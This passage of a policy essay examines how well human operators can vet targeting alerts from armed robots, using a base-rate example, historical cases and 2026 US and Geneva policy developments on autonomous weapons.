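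According to the introduction to *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, ChinaTalk's interview with Horowitz, he sees less risk in killer drones than in generals who trust their dashboards too much. This seems right about the scale of the harm, since a general's mistake can kill many more people, but it doesn't make the operator's problem any smaller.

### Twenty false alarms for two armed people

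The number of wrong approvals depends on how rare real targets are, and this effect is easy to underestimate. The following figures are invented for illustration.

Suppose an armed robot watches a street while 1,000 people pass, two of them carrying guns. Its software flags 95% of armed people and wrongly flags 2% of everyone else. On average, it produces 1.9 alerts for the two armed people and about 20 for the 998 unarmed people, so about 20 of the roughly 22 alerts the operator sees are false.

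The table shows how many unarmed people the operator approves as targets, assuming that he correctly approves every armed person the software flags.

| False alerts the operator rejects | Unarmed people approved | Armed people approved | Share of approvals that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 1.9 | 91% |
| 70% | 6 | 1.9 | 76% |
| 90% | 2 | 1.9 | 51% |
| 99% | 0.2 | 1.9 | 10% |

Even if an operator rejects nine out of ten false alerts, which is a good rate, about half of the people he approves as targets are unarmed. If he rejects seven out of ten, three-quarters are unarmed. For only one in ten of his approvals to be wrong, he has to reject 99% of the false alerts. If he deferred to the software on 60% of them, roughly the rate at which Holbrook's participants deferred to the robot, he would approve 12 unarmed people.

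A better detector helps, but less than one might hope. If the false alarm rate were halved to 1%, the careful operator would still approve one unarmed person along with 1.9 armed ones. A second operator would help a great deal if the two operators' mistakes were independent, because two people who each reject 90% of false alerts would let through only 0.2 of them. If both look at the same blurred picture, they will tend to make the same mistakes, and the second operator will help much less.

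An alert arrives every two or three minutes if the 1,000 people pass in an hour, and every 27 seconds if they pass in ten minutes, as they might when a crowd leaves a stadium.

The operator may also reject correct alerts. Someone who has dismissed 15 false alarms in a row has good reason to expect the next one to be false. An operator who rejected every alert without looking would be right 91% of the time but would miss both armed people. An army will press its operators to approve more alerts when it is losing soldiers to missed targets and fewer when it has just shot a civilian, even if the detector has not changed.

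The example also favors the software by treating an armed person as a proper target. In war, a person with a rifle may be a farmer, an ally or a surrendering soldier. In an American city, the person may be carrying the gun legally. The law on police use of force depends on whether someone is an immediate threat, which no camera can detect.

### When the machine is right and the person is wrong

People don't necessarily do better without machines. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system had correctly recorded the airliner as climbing. Crew members, who were in a gunfight with Iranian boats at the time, reported that it was descending towards them, and the captain believed them. The airliner would have been saved if they had trusted the computer more, the opposite of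 what would probably have saved the Tornado.

Breast cancer screening is a good example of a person and a machine working well together, and its target is nearly as rare as the gunmen in the invented street. In a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women, whose full screening results appeared in 2025, radiologists who used AI to help read breast scans found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, while pairs of radiologists working without it found 5.0. The radiologists using AI also did 44% less reading, and false alarms hardly rose.

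A robot's operator has few of the advantages that made this possible. The radiologist has a sharp picture, no one is shooting at her, and a suspicious scan leads to another test rather than immediate treatment. An alert from an armed robot could work the same way if the operator responded by sending a drone for a closer look or calling out to the person. If the operator shoots on the alert alone, an ordinary error rate kills bystanders.

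The defence of autonomous weapons rests on a similar comparison. The subtitle of the ChinaTalk interview compares an autonomous weapon with an artillery shell as one might compare a driverless taxi with a human driver. A shell kills whoever is where it lands, so a robot that chose wrongly one time in ten could still be better than shelling the same street. This argument is good where the alternative is shelling, but weak for a patrol, a guard post or a police siege, where the alternative is usually that nobody fires.

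### Who takes the blame

When such a system kills the wrong person, its operator may become what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, in a 2019 article, called a *moral crumple zone*. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the operator absorbs the blame for a failure that he or she had little power to prevent, which protects the reputation of the technology and of the organisation that built it.

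One of her examples is a self-driving Uber test car that killed a woman crossing a road in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. The safety driver had been looking at a phone. Uber had also switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own software was driving. Prosecutors decided that the company was not criminally liable but charged the driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

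The driver was at fault, but so was the company, which had given one person the dull job of watching a machine that nearly always worked. Only the driver came before a criminal court.

The promise of a human in the loop could also shift responsibility for a gun mount's mistakes onto its operator. If the operator in the invented street shoots an unarmed man, his commanders can truthfully say that a person made the decision. Yet the maker, the testers and the commander who sent the robot there could have used the detector's error rate and the small share of people carrying guns to work out beforehand that a careful operator would approve shooting about one unarmed person for every armed one.

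Excusing the operator altogether would also be a mistake. A person who expects to answer for a shot will probably look harder before approving it, and a system in which nobody is accountable is worse than one that blames the wrong person. Investigators need evidence of who knew what. Without records from the robot, they know only that the operator pressed the button. If the robot saves the image he saw, the suggestion, the stated confidence and how long he took, they can tell a careless operator from one who was likely to fail because of how the system was set up.

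### What has changed since 2023

According to Liang's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon on 9 January 2026 to require AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. The directive requiring human judgement stayed in force, and Liang still described the requirement as established policy that summer, so Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) goes too far in interpreting the department's new AI policy as apparently dropping it. But the department did turn against Anthropic, an AI company that refused to let the department use its models in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans.

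On 5 June 2026, President Donald Trump ordered an update of the directive within 90 days and a review every year after that. The order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, puts the directive on a fixed revision cycle for the first time, as CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the 3 September deadline. An opinion article that week, the Washington Examiner's *Trump’s AI mandate*, treated the update as still to come.

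The memorandum requires AI systems to be "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. That describes a human on the loop, who supervises the system, rather than one in the loop, who must approve each shot. The memorandum also orders agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system that American forces depend on. Boston Dynamics reserves the right to disable any Spot that a buyer arms, and military buyers would presumably have to strike out a clause like that.

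Gallego (2026), a letter from an Arizona senator to Hegseth a week after the memorandum, warned against a rushed update that compressed testing or curtailed the human judgement of commanders and operators. Senators from both parties had by then tried to put some of the directive into law. In the annual defence bill that it finished on 10 June, the Senate Armed Services Committee would oblige the Pentagon to:

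- let operators supervise autonomous weapons, intervene and end an attack
- build in a way to fall back to manual control
- keep records of the data and logic behind each choice of target
- log failures, unintended behaviour and near misses in a central repository.

The bill repeats the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but, as NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reported, doesn't specify what that judgment would look like. The related text before the U.S. Senate (2026) would also have personnel "consistently monitor" the weapons, which is again supervision rather than approval of each shot. The records are the most valuable part, for the reasons Elish's work suggests. Liang thought the provisions faced an uncertain path through Congress, where the House version was vaguer and left more to the Pentagon. The office that would run the tests also faced a proposed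 two-thirds budget cut.

The armed forces are reorganising to use many more of these machines. On 30 September Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which is to bring the services' scattered drone and robot programmes under one four-star commander (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). An internal memo of 30 November set a target of 1 October 2027 for it to begin operating (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines*). The Pentagon needs Congress to pass legislation for a full command, but according to the memo, Hegseth could delegate existing powers if Congress did not act.

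The new command could make approvals better or worse. The same memo told the services to set up career fields for robotics specialists, and people who spend years with a system are more likely to learn how it fails than infantrymen who receive it a month before they deploy. But the mission statement in the memo is about building unmanned forces quickly and cheaply. One operator per robot is expensive, and a command that has to keep costs down will want each operator to handle more machines, which means more alerts and less time to review each one.

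### The Geneva decision

On 21 November 2026, after five days of talks in Geneva, the 128 countries in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed to start drawing up an international instrument on lethal autonomous weapons, and gave themselves two years. The convention restricts particular weapons and its members decide by consensus, so any of them can block a decision. An expert group had done three years of preparatory work and adopted its final report on 4 September, its chair told a United Nations meeting.

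Most countries wanted a binding treaty. The United States and Russia, which have the technology, were reluctant, according to AFP's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). Løvold reported in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) that Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate". The countries therefore agreed to "elaborate" an instrument, whose legal status remains open. The Stop Killer Robots coalition called the mandate watered down, and the headline of ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) was also unflattering.

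The conference's president, Julien Thoni, told AFP that the drafters should work out which weapons humanitarian law already forbids and which ones countries may keep under regulation. To do that, they will have to agree on a standard of human control, and governments have put forward several. The Cove, an Australian Army website, lists "appropriate human oversight" in Britain's rules and "appropriate levels of judgment and care" in NATO's. It also reports that 42 countries called for "meaningful human control" in September 2025. The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that countries have not even agreed on a definition of the weapons.

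Any of these phrases could apply to an operator with 27 seconds and one blurred picture. A numerical standard would be harder to agree on but much easier to check. It might set a minimum decision time, require a second source of information before a robot fires at a person, and make armies test their operators with planted false alarms and record how many the operators reject.

### Outside the armed forces

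All of these rules and proposals concern armies. The directive binds only the Department of Defense, and the American government has no equivalent for weapons that police or border agents might use, as Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic pointed out after the 2023 revision. A military robot that autonomously sprayed people with tear gas would need two senior reviews, because the directive covers non-lethal force against people. Customs and Border Protection or a city police force could field the same robot without such reviews, unless a state or local law required them.

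If a police force armed a robot, a larger share of its alerts would be false than in military use, because real targets are rarer on a city street than at a front line. Police officers would therefore need better evidence before each shot than soldiers do, and no rule yet requires anyone to measure how often police operators would approve a mistaken shot.
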